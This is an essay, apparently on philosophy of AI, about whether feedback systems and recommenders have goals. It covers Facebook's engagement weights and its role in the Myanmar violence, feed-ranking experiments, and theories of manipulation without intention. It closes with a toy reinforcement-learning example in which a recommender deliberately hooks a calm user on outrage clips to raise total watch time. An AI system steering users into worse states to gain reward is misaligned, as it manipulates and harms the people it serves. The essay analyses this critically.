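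A marble in a bowl passes too. It reaches the bottom from any side and returns if pushed away. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions, but Bedau gives a counterexample to each version. If a system with a goal must have two independent forces restoring it to its end state, a steel pendulum hung over a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. If the system's own structure must bring about the balance, the marble still passes, because it would stop returning if someone smashed the bowl.

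Bedau thinks the marble's lack of a goal can't be explained by saying that goals depend partly on an observer's interest and nobody cares where the marble ends up. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest no human being, and a person who cares deeply about the marble does not give it a goal by caring. Bedau thinks these tests fail because they leave out value.

The 1943 paper partly answered this objection by allowing purpose only in active behaviour, where the thing itself supplies the energy of its response. A marble has only the energy that the push and gravity give it, so it would not qualify. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defence in 1950 when they accepted the compass needle as purposeful. The energy condition would not have been enough anyway. The Sun supplies its own energy and regulates itself by negative feedback. If its core burns too fast, the core heats up and expands,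 which cools it and slows the burning. Yet few people would say that the Sun is trying to keep its output steady.

The most plausible difference between the Sun and a thermostat is their histories. A thermostat contains a part that is there because it corrects the temperature, while nothing in the Sun is there because it regulates the burning. If that is the right distinction, identifying goals requires facts about function as well as behaviour.

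### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett asked which methods an observer can successfully use to predict a system's behavior. He described three, which he called stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from materials and physical laws. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so a physicist can calculate how far the strip will bend as the room warms. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores these physical details and assumes that the device works as its makers intended. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict that the heating will come on when the room drops below the set temperature.

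An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 18 and that the boiler would warm it, so it will switch on the boiler. Each move away from physics saves work but allows new mistakes. For example, a mercury thermometer heated to 500 degrees is ruined, and nobody can predict what it will do from what thermometers are for.

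In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett turned this advice about prediction into a claim about what minds are. He argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is no further fact about whether it *really* has beliefs and desires.

Without some restriction, the intentional stance would count everything as a believer. Dennett considered a lectern in a lecture hall. One could say it wants to stay at the centre of the intellectual world and believes it is already there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but everyone knew that already. The intentional stance is worth using only where it yields predictions that the simpler stances do not, or yield only with far more work.

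The thermostat is barely better than the lectern in this respect, because the design stance already predicts nearly everything it does. Dennett also treated it as a minimal case because nothing inside it makes its states concern heat rather than water. If an engineer disconnects the control mechanism from the boiler and attaches it to a float and a valve, it will regulate the water in a tank. Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by adding a camera that detects shivering occupants, some facts about geography and the weather, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, the mechanism would work in fewer other settings, and people would have more reason to say its states are about this room and its warmth. Dennett thought there was no particular point in this series at which real belief begins.

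### Is useful prediction enough?

An obvious objection is that it can be useful to describe something as having a mind even if it doesn't have one. People find it useful to say that a chess program wants to get its queen out early, or that a plant is looking for the light, and many would add that they don't mean it literally. The infants in Csibra and Gergely's experiment predicted the path of a drawn circle by attributing to it a goal it did not have.

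Dennett replied that the observer chooses whether to take the stance, but does not choose whether it works. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he explained this with an idea from information theory, on which a pattern exists in some data if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing every item. Take a grid of 900 dots in black and white stripes, in which a printing fault has flipped one dot in ten at random. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who describes the stripes and then corrects the errors needs on average only

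−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

for each dot, or about 420 bits in all, plus a few more to describe the stripes. If the fault had flipped half the dots, the corrections alone would take all 900 bits and the stripes would be of no help. The saving depends on the dots and would be there if nobody had noticed it.

Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. He imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, and so foresee each twitch of a stockbroker's fingers as he dialled to place an order. They would still miss something if they did not see that he could have placed the same order by letter, with quite different movements and the same effect on the market. The order he wanted to place is the pattern that links those different movements.

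This is a good answer to the charge that the stance is only a projection. It also rules out attributing a goal to the circle. The circle kept jumping after the experimenters removed the obstacle, so the goal no longer predicted its path, and the pattern was too narrow to count as reliable and voluminous.

Dennett's answer is less convincing to people who think it matters how a system produces its behaviour. In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine converses just by looking up the next line. Someone who treated it as a thoughtful person would predict it well, although Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. Dennett replied that the list would be too vast for any physical machine to store, and that a real system that performed as well would need an inner organisation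 that kept track of its surroundings. He is very likely right. But if Block's machine is ruled out because it lacks that organisation, then successful prediction looks more like evidence of a mind than like all there is to having one.

The objection is weaker against claims about goals, because tests showing that a system reliably steers toward an outcome are most of the evidence anyone could want that it has that goal. Desires and intentions may still depend on the system's internal workings, as some theories hold.

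### Functions that come from history

Under Wright's formula, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. The formula does not mention minds, so it covers thermostats as easily as hearts, but it also covers some accidents. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a scientist who builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, which the scientist notices, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. By Wright's formula, the leak's function is therefore to release gas, or even to knock out the scientist, though most people would say it has no function.

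Ruth Millikan's account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) excludes the leak because it requires a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has a function if it descends by copying from earlier things that had a certain effect, and that effect helps explain why the copying continued. Philosophers call these functions "selected effects". Hearts qualify, but the leak has no ancestors, so its existence can't be explained by earlier leaks having disabled scientists.

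Millikan also accounted for new inventions, such as the first thermostat, which had no ancestors to be copied from. They have a derived function, which they get from whatever produced them. If an inventor makes a device to control heat, controlling heat is its function, even if it is the only one in the world and never works. Later thermostats also have a direct function, because manufacturers kept copying the designs that controlled heat.

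An object can acquire a new function without any change inside it. Dennett imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters that ends up in Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. At first, accepting the local coin is an error. But if a Panamanian company chooses such machines because they accept that coin, accepting it becomes their function.

Training adds another kind of history. A modern recommender gets most of its prediction rules from training, not directly from its developers. The software starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them to reduce prediction error. On Wright's account, each number has its final value because that value improves predictions, so improving predictions is its function. Millikan's account fits training less neatly, because the procedure calculates which way to move each number instead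 of copying the best of many competing variants. But companies also test rival versions of a recommender on different groups of users and carry the winner's features into the next version. This selection by copying gives those features a function in Millikan's direct sense.

Something can have a function in any of these senses without having a goal. A heart does not steer towards anything by itself. Sensors in the arteries register blood pressure, the brainstem responds to them, and nerves speed the heart up or slow it down. A transplanted heart, which has lost those nerves, still pumps but no longer adjusts quickly when its owner stands up. The goal of steady blood pressure belongs to the larger system, which acts partly through the heart. Something can also have a goal without being for anything. A working torpedo thrown together by a storm in a scrapyard would still steer towards ships.

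An ordinary homing torpedo has both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Its function is to sink ships for the navy, while its goal is to steer towards noise. In 1943 Allied crews exploited the difference by towing noisemakers behind their ships, and German acoustic torpedoes turned towards them.

Nahas would deny that the torpedo has a goal of its own. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out, and argues that real purposes belong to agents that pursue a whole way of life, as organisms do. The navy chose the torpedo's task, but the navy was not steering when the torpedo turned towards a decoy, and would have steered it elsewhere if it could. Where a goal came from and which system is now pursuing it are separate questions. Dennett added that natural selection designed people too, so coming from outside the system can hardly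 disqualify a goal.

### A feed that adjusts to clicks

A video feed could estimate how likely a user is to click on each kind of video and put the most likely first. After showing a video, it compares its estimate, p, with the result, y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and adds k × (y − p) to the estimate. If the estimate for cooking videos is 0.30 and k is 0.1, a click raises the estimate to 0.37 and no click lowers it to 0.27.

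This rule is very close to the torpedo's, but here the error is the gap between a prediction and a result. Correcting it makes the feed more accurate but does not directly produce more clicks. The clicks come from the second step, when the feed shows whatever has the highest estimate. Together the two steps behave as if directed to a goal. If the user tires of cooking, the estimate for cooking falls until football overtakes it, and the clicks recover. Rosenblueth and colleagues could count this as purposeful, but the comparison with the torpedo is imperfect. The torpedo's error is zero when it is on course, while there is no number of clicks at which the feed has reached its goal. The feed can also contain positive feedback, because a video at the top of the screen may draw clicks just by being there, which keeps it at the top.

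Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, argue that recommenders pursue goals, and compare them with ant colonies building nests. They define an agent as anything that can choose among actions that affect its environment. An agent is autonomous if its internal states, shaped by its past and present interactions with the environment, determine its choices. It is goal-driven if one can model it as choosing actions by their expected results, and if on average it does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. An ant colony meets these conditions even though no ant is in charge, as does a video recommender whose engineers don't choose each video.

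They think a recommender can be autonomous even if a company sets its goal. American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, a destination none of them chose, but each finds its own way there. They contrast recommenders with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay people to do small tasks such as labelling photographs. Someone outside that system specifies each task, so the system as a whole is usually not autonomous.

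The comparison with ants also changes which agent has the goal. Cristianini and colleagues attribute it to a "social machine" made up of the software and its users, whose clicks supply judgements that no algorithm could make alone. Their clearest example is an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score by guessing the same word for it. The game as a whole produces accurate labels, and experiments suggested that 5,000 players could label over 400 million images in a month. The players want to win and need not know that they are labelling anything. Similarly, people who open a video site to find something to watch are part of a system that steers towards keeping them there.

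These are good reasons for saying that recommenders have goals, but the test counts too many outcomes as goals. Suppose that users click on 2% of posts when a feed shows them at random and 5% when it ranks them, and that ranking also raises the share of users who end the day angry from 10% to 15%. The ranked feed does better than chance at both outcomes, so it passes the test for both. Cristianini and colleagues endorse the management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does" and define a system's end as the net effect of its choices, which leaves little room for side effects. To work out which outcome the feed steers towards, we would need a situation in which more clicks don't go with more anger, for example one where calm posts draw more clicks.

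Dennett's view gives somewhat more reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the feed than to the thermostat. The feed holds a separate estimate for every user and kind of video, and someone who says that it "thinks" a user likes football and "wants" a click can predict its next choice without examining millions of numbers. But nearly all these predictions are of one kind, and anyone who knows that the software ranks by expected clicks can make most of them from the design stance. The pattern in the feed's behavior is therefore much simpler than the one Dennett had in mind for people.

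On the historical accounts, if the company keeps the ranking software because it draws clicks, and copies the versions that draw more, then drawing clicks is the software's function. Whether making people angry is also its function depends on how the anger comes about. The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the difference between being selected and being selected *for* something. The toy is a tube with a series of sieves, and the balls small enough to reach the bottom happen to be green. The sieves select for small size, and the colour comes along with it. Anger might accompany clicks in the same way, for instance if the videos that people click on most also happen to annoy them afterwards. But if people click *because* they are angry, then making them angry is how the software draws clicks, just as contracting is how the heart pumps blood. Making people angry would then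 be part of the software's function, even if nobody at the company had chosen it and no part of the software registered anger.

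## Facebook's engagement ranking and the violence in Myanmar

In 2017 the army of Myanmar killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years on Facebook, the only part of the internet that many people in Myanmar used. Some of it came from accounts that the army ran in secret. At the time, Facebook selected and ordered the posts in people's feeds largely by predicting how they would respond.

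### How the feed scores a post

For each post that could appear in a user's feed, the software estimates how likely that user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted chance of the first kind of response, such as a like, and w₁ is the number of points that response is worth. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B the chances are 4% and 5%. A like is always worth one point.

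| Points for a comment | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | A |
| 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79 | B |
| 30 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.04 + 1.50 = 1.54 | B |

Post B ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 1.5 points. The user and the posts are the same in every row, so only the weight changes the order.

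In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that people choose the weights applied to the probabilities machine learning produces. Platforms rank by engagement, he writes, because they can see almost immediately whether someone commented on a post. A company may care more about whether its users are still there in a year, but it can't use that to choose a post now. The predictions are poor for any one person, since people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, but they are accurate across millions of people.

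### The weights of 2018 and what Facebook's staff found

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to bring friends and family closer and improve users' well-being. Internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen in 2021 show that Facebook also made the change because people had been commenting, liking and sharing less, and it feared they would eventually leave.

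Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the weights from an internal Facebook note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was sharing a post without adding text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment of about five words could qualify. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that even a single-character comment was worth 15.

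Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In the example above, if only strangers would respond to post B, its score would fall from 0.79 to 0.24, just below post A's 0.25. The multipliers could keep a quarrel between strangers below a quiet post from a friend, unless the quarrel drew enough responses to outweigh the lower multiplier.

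Within months of the change, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was now doing best on the platform. His example was a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that Facebook's data scientists took up the complaint and wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

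The publishers and parties were not impartial, since the publishers had lost traffic and the parties had their own attacks to excuse. But Facebook's researchers also studied users' behaviour. In November 2018, one of them found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers and domains. In 2019, others found that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts.

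The best evidence comes from Facebook's changes to the formula. The company had been giving extra points to posts that people further down a chain of shares were likely to pass on. In early tests, reducing this bonus for political and health posts cut the spread of false material. In September 2020 the company cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero. According to Merrill and Oremus, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

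In April 2020, a colleague proposed applying the first change more widely. Zuckerberg was willing to test this, but not to launch it if it would materially reduce interactions. He could no longer say that nobody had foreseen the spread of false posts, but his response doesn't show that he wanted them to spread.

### The army's campaign

On 25 August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked government forces in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers killed and raped Rohingya civilians and burned their villages. A week later the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his Facebook page that the country had no Rohingya race.

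The army also posted in disguise. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a United Nations body that collects evidence for criminal trials, studied 43 pages that Facebook had taken down in 2018. Some covered celebrity news, and most showed no link to the army. But they shared administrators and internet addresses, and often posted the same material within minutes of one another. Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* reports that the investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on these pages from the second half of 2017. This is hard to explain without an intention to turn people against the Rohingya, although the evidence for that intention rests more on coordination and disguise than on written orders like those from St Petersburg.

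Others spread the same material for their own reasons. Nationalist monks preached against Muslims under their own names. In 2016 Facebook brought Instant Articles to Myanmar, which paid publishers according to the views and clicks they got. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes what followed, drawing on research by Victoire Rio, who worked on digital rights in the country. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate media. By 2018 clickbait sites had replaced all six, and some could earn ten times the average salary. Many of them repeated stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. Rio found that the people behind them were not necessarily political, and some even supported the elected government. They copied whatever drew a response, and the feed selected posts in much the same way.

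### What the ranking added

Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) reported that in March 2018 the chairman of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar said social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis. The mission's report that autumn was more cautious, calling the role of social media significant and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had made people more receptive to calls for violence. These findings are about posts on Facebook, regardless of how they reached readers. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, told Amnesty International that the mission had not considered Facebook's ranking system because it had no information about how the system worked.

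In November 2018 Facebook made a still narrower admission, about moderation. It said that it hadn't been doing enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence offline. Its moderation failures are well documented. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. When the UN mission reported a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor and drew comments demanding his death, Facebook replied four times that the post broke no rules.

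Amnesty International goes further and concludes that the algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. Its most revealing example is from 2014, after a false rumour of rape on Facebook had set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Activists and Facebook produced stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for people to post under hateful material. Matt Schissler, a researcher in Myanmar at the time, said that the software counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, and so showed the post to more people. An aid worker who had been in Rakhine remembered that in 2017 the vilest comments appeared first and that he never saw a call for calm in the feed. Facebook banned U Wirathu, the best known of the anti-Muslim monks, in 2018. In 2020 it discovered that over 70% of the views of one of his videos had come from its own software playing the video automatically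 after another one.

None of this evidence measures the ranking's effect in 2017. The stickers came before the violence, the video came after it, and the aid worker could compare his feed only with what he thought it should have contained. The 2018 weights came too late to play any part, but the feed already favoured engaging posts, and in 2017 it had begun to count an emoji reaction as five likes. The ranking therefore very likely gave posts against the Rohingya more readers than a chronological feed would have, though nobody has published an estimate of how many more. Some of those posts would have spread anyway, since people share what their friends share.

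Whether reading the posts led people to violence is even less certain. Soldiers did most of the killing, under generals whose hostility to the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. According to an assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018, the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. In a study of the Rwandan genocide that Amnesty International cites, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a radio station calling for murder with villages that could not, often because hills blocked the signal. Killings were 65 to 77% higher where people could hear it. This shows that propaganda can cause killing on a large scale, but the same method can't isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking, because no part of Myanmar had Facebook without it.

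Counting hateful posts may also miss part of the effect. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that a genocide depends on "in-group policing" too, which is pressure on members of the majority to support it. The post about the national traitor is probably an example. If the feed spread posts like that one, it may have silenced people who would have objected, and their own posts would not show this.

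### Did the algorithms decide?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that Facebook's algorithms share the blame for the violence because they themselves decided to spread hate when they could have recommended cooking classes or sermons on compassion. He thinks something can pursue goals and make decisions without feeling anything, so he doesn't claim that the algorithms were conscious. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he says that the owner of a printing press decides what to print, but an AI starts to make such decisions itself.

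Harari is right that no engineer picked the posts. The software made billions of choices between posts based on what it had learned from earlier users, and nobody at Facebook could have predicted most of these choices. They count as decisions if a decision requires nothing more than that.

Facebook's feed ranked posts by score, so "decided to spread hate" misleadingly suggests that the hatred was itself a reason for the ranking. A shopper who always takes the cheapest loaf may likewise bring home stale bread every day without ever deciding to buy stale bread. If cooking classes had drawn more comments in Myanmar, the same software with the same weights would have filled the country's feeds with them. Harari compares the algorithms to newspaper editors, but unlike the software, an editor who prints a hateful story to sell papers has read it, and someone could argue with her about it.

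Facebook had answered a similar accusation before Harari made his. In his 2021 essay *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, objected to the picture of people as victims of machines and wrote that it takes two to tango. The essay, which SmartCompany republished at length, compares users and the feed to a couple making dinner. One chooses the ingredients at the supermarket and the other cooks, so both make the meal. In the same way, users choose their friends and pages, and the feed arranges what those friends and pages post. Clegg also said that people at Facebook set the rules, which is a useful correction to Harari. According to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*, he warned against the "false comfort" of thinking that machines had manipulated us all along.

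Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* replied that this assumes rational users making informed decisions. The comparison with dinner has more specific faults. A shopper who picks mushrooms wants mushrooms, but when someone commented "this is a lie" under a post about the Rohingya, the feed treated the comment as a reason to show them more such posts. In 2020, videos that started automatically, without users choosing them, made up 53% of the time people in Myanmar spent watching video on Facebook. The comparison also leaves out the Rohingya, who suffered most and had no say in how Buddhist users and the ranking system shaped those users' feeds.

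Still, Clegg's main point is sound, and Narayanan, who is no defender of the company, agrees that users and algorithms jointly produce many of the effects of social media. It is still possible to find out what the ranking contributes by turning it off and seeing what changes.

### Experiments that change the feed

Several research teams have tried this by giving similar people different feeds. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected about ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and ten that the person would have seen in chronological order, then asked what the person thought of each tweet. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards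 the opposing political side, compared with 38%. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political tweets.

This comparison shows that engagement ranking favours hostile posts, though by less than its harshest critics suggest, because the unranked feed also contained many angry posts. It is not evidence that the posts changed readers' views or behaviour.

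Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested that in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, than a comparison group did, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers estimated that this equalled about three years of change in American attitudes. That is a large effect for ten days, although nobody knows whether it would have lasted.

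In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook to turn off its ranking for some users for long enough to measure any effect on their politics, which neither of the experiments above did. For three months around the 2020 US election, more than 23,000 users had either their usual feed or a chronological one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil language, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of users with the usual feed.

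A 2026 study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, may explain why. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or an unranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users moved from the unranked feed to the ranked one became more conservative in some of their views, for example about the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. If Facebook's ranking worked similarly, Guess and colleagues would have switched it off too late to see the change.

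Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties, so their results don't simply confirm Piccardi's. X's ranking may have favoured conservative posts because they drew more responses or because of something else in its design. All four studies were of Americans, who had plenty of other sources of news. In Myanmar, where many people had few others, the effects could have been much larger, but this is a guess.

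### Two kinds of side effect

When Facebook's data scientists wrote about side effects, they meant angrier politics. People also call the violence in Myanmar a side effect of the feed, but the two outcomes relate differently to engagement, which the software was built to increase.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* it, which he illustrated with a toy that sieves balls by size, helps to separate the promotion of enraging posts from the violence. In the feed, an enraging post angers a reader, who comments on it, and the comment raises the score of similar posts. If posts draw comments by making people angry, the feed selects for posts that enrage. The burning of a village is not on this causal path to engagement, because the comment has already been counted and the score would be the same if the reader had done nothing more.

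The feed would have ranked the posts just as high if they had drawn as many comments without contributing to any violence, and it would have ranked them low if they had contributed to violence without drawing any response on Facebook. The violence therefore does not explain why the feed ranked them highly. The army, however, may well have used the same posts to bring about the violence, or at least to build public support for it. Whether an outcome is a side effect thus depends on whose selection or plan one is asking about.

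However, violence can itself increase engagement. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of the nationalist monks, and found that interactions rose by 200% around the attacks of August 2017. But the feed scored each post only by the immediate responses to it, so comments on other posts in August could not raise the ranking of a June post that might have helped to prepare the violence. A system that learned from what happened weeks later might favour such a post, and so select for violence.

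It is also not obvious that the anger was a means to engagement. Links with more negative comments got more clicks, which suggests that it was. But when Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions, people were just as active as before, so at least some of the anger had not been needed to keep them there. Until then, the formula had awarded points for "angry" reactions directly, so the feed favoured enraging posts partly because of a weight that someone at Facebook had set.

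Harm that the feed selects for is harder to prevent than harm that is only a side effect. If the feed selects for enraging posts, then when one is removed, the next most enraging post takes its place. The aid worker in Rakhine, whose friends reported hundreds of posts threatening him, compared it to a game of whack-a-mole. The feed does not replace an outcome that isn't a means to engagement. If police had protected a village from a mob, the feed would not have adjusted to produce another mob. A company can still be responsible for harm that its software did not select for, and activists had been warning Facebook about Myanmar since 2012.

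### Manipulation without an intention

Many people would say that a feed like this manipulates its users. On the usual philosophical view, manipulating someone requires intending to get them to do something, with too little concern for them as a person who makes up their own mind. If the feed has no intentions, only its makers could be manipulating its users.

In "Manipulative Machines", Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue that this leaves out real cases. Their summary, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds software to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. The software comes to pair extremist videos calling for insurrection with advertisements for guns, because the combination holds almost everyone's attention. Some viewers enjoy the videos, and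 others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, yet something seems to have manipulated the viewers who are repelled.

Pepp and colleagues define manipulation without requiring intention. On their account, behaviour is manipulative if it influences a person in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making, and if its tendency to do so partly explains why the behaviour is there. The software meets both conditions, since it shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to. The second condition is needed to rule out cases like the following. Daniel, three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is suddenly desperate for a drink. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's rational decision-making but has not manipulated him,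 because the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

Their condition is close to Wright's formula for functions, and it divides the Myanmar case the same way Sober's distinction does. The feed could count as manipulating people into angry comments, because that influence helps explain why it showed them those posts. It did not manipulate anyone into violence, though the army may have.

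The condition still seems to count too many things as manipulation. Babies may have evolved large eyes and round cheeks partly because these features make adults care for them before they reason about it. If so, the effect helps explain why the features exist, but few people would say that a newborn's face manipulates its parents. Pepp and colleagues could accept that it does and call such manipulation harmless, but the word would then lose much of its force as an accusation. It is also hard to say what someone would rationally have chosen to watch. Milli's study offers a rough substitute, since it asked people which tweets they wanted, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose.

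Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that an influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and is indifferent to whether it shows people any reasons. An honest adviser also wants to be effective, but she chooses her words to help the other person see the reasons for her advice. Klenk rejects the popular idea that manipulation has to be hidden. His example is a digital health assistant that looks at someone's purchases and tells them to be ashamed of the meal they have just ordered, which may well be manipulative even though it conceals nothing.

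Facebook's ranking formula has a term for the chance that someone will comment on a post, but none for whether the post gives them a good reason to believe anything. Facebook has since added surveys that ask whether a post was worth people's time. These might make the ranking somewhat more sensitive to this, though people can also feel that a post was worth their time when it was merely entertaining.

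Klenk's view has trouble with some innocent cases. He says that dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation. But an applicant may choose a suit purely because it works, without caring whether it tells the employer anything relevant. It is also unclear what it means for software to be indifferent. A thermostat doesn't consider anyone's reasons either, and it would be odd to fault it for that. Perhaps the relevant indifference is that of people who could have considered users' reasons and didn't. Merrill and Oremus report that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the "angry" reaction on posts they disliked. At the time, that click made Facebook's formula more likely to show them similar posts.

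## A recommender trained to plan ahead

Facebook's feed scored each post only by the immediate responses it was likely to get, but developers can also train a recommender on what users do later. If users watch more after changing in some way, this training can favour recommendations that cause that change.

### Three ways to train a recommender

In supervised learning, developers supply many examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its answers are close to the right ones. For a recommender, the input might describe a user and a video, and the answer might be how long that user watched. The procedure treats the examples as independent, so a prediction about one does not affect which example comes next.

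A bandit algorithm learns the result only of the choice it makes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can find out what each machine pays only by playing it. A recommender that always shows documentaries collects no data on how long people would watch anything else, so bandit algorithms sometimes try an option that looks worse, which is called exploration. A contextual bandit also uses the context, meaning who the user is and what they have just watched. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mathematics treats each choice as a complete one-step problem and assumes that the next context does not depend on what the system has already shown.

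Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The system observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new state that depends partly on what it did. Training aims at the largest total over the whole sequence:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters and the system is greedy. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for a music recommender, so a like ten tracks from now is worth about a third of a like on the current track.

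### A calm user and a hooked user

Suppose that a video service has only two kinds of video and that its users are either calm or hooked on outrage. They watch for these lengths of time:

| | Documentary | Outrage clip |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 10 minutes | 8 minutes, and the user becomes hooked |
| Hooked user | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

The recommender makes three choices for a user who starts out calm, and a user who becomes hooked stays hooked. A greedy recommender shows a documentary each time, because a calm user watches it for 10 minutes and the clip for only 8. The user stays calm, and the total is 30 minutes. A planning recommender shows the clip first, which hooks the user, and gets 8 + 20 + 20 = 48 minutes.

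The planner works backwards. With two choices left, it can get 40 minutes of viewing from a hooked user and 28 from a calm one, because a clip followed by another clip (8 + 20) beats two documentaries (10 + 10). With three choices left, starting with a documentary therefore gives at most 10 + 28 = 38 minutes, while starting with a clip gives 8 + 40 = 48. The planner picks the clip, which brings in two fewer minutes at first but twelve more over the next two choices.

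This does not require giving the future much weight. Showing the clip first still scores higher, 12.8 to 12.4, even if each choice counts for only a fifth as much as the one before it.

A system can arrive at the same policy without anyone giving it the table. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the software keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that follows from each action in each state. After every choice it moves the estimate towards

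r + γ × (the highest Q in the new state)

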